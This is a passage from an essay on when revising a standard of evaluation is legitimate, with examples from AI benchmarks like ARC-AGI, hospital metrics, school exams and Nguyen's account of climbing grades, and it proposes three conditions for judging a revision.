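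A sceptic can answer the charge that she has changed the goal by naming what the old test missed and proposing a new one that a machine could pass. It should also be a test she would accept for people. The latest version of ARC-AGI met this standard, since people could solve it and the best models at first could not. Later models did well on it, so a sceptic who is still unconvinced has to name another ability that they lack. Enthusiasts have a similar obligation. Someone who takes a high score as proof of general intelligence but blames the next low score on an unfair test is protecting her claim in the same way as a sceptic who rejects a test without saying what it missed.

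### Judging a revision

None of these writers offers a general way to tell a legitimate revision from a self-serving one. The conditions below are a synthesis of their arguments and the earlier examples, not an established theory.

The reasons for a revision should hold regardless of who gains from it. The minister counted waiting times from when patients reached the hospital because people in ambulances are waiting too, which is true whether a hospital's figure rises or falls. People can guard against bias by agreeing on the new rule before anyone calculates the new scores. Those who would gain from a revision can still be right that it is needed, and the hospital that loses most from a flawed measure may be the first to notice the flaw.

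A good revision also explains earlier judgements instead of discarding them. People came to trust thermometers over their own sensations of warmth, but thermometers also helped explain those sensations. Lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand because the hand is colder than the water. A school that adopts a new history exam should be able to say why its teachers thought highly of pupils who now do badly. Perhaps those pupils had good memories and the old exam tested dates. The law-school applicant who has stopped asking whether a school suits her, by contrast, hasn't found a mistake in her old question.

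Finally, the people affected should endorse the change, preferably after living with both standards. Endorsement alone is too weak a test, because people often welcome value capture. They buy step counters for the extra motivation, and someone who has come to care only about steps will be satisfied with the result. Involving people earlier helps. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), managers were less prone to surrogation when they had helped to select the strategy.

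But taking part doesn't prevent every loss. Nguyen gives a lightly fictionalised account of how humanities departments at his university chose which goals to press the administration on. Everyone had a say, and everyone approved of the result, which was 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen had also wanted to encourage creative work, which they all cared about, but it was left out because nobody could think of a way to track it over the years.

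Nguyen's own switch from climbing grades to elegance is a hard case because he made it while failing by the old standard. A climber who stops improving and decides that grades never mattered may only be protecting his pride. Nguyen says climbing for grades filled his days with exhaustion and dread, which would be a good reason for anyone to stop. But he also says he felt inadequate because he couldn't progress, so it isn't clear that his reasons were independent of what he stood to gain.

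He does better on the second condition. He can explain why the grades had seemed sensible, since climbers broadly agree on them and some flourish by pursuing them, and he doesn't claim that those climbers are mistaken. He is the person most affected and, having lived with both standards, he endorses the second, though a climber protecting his pride would too. He also came to notice more detail in his own movement, which counts in his favour and which a climbing partner could partly check by watching him. He could also ask himself whether he would have switched if he had been moving up the grades. If so, he probably found out what he wanted from climbing. If not, he may only have found a standard he could meet.
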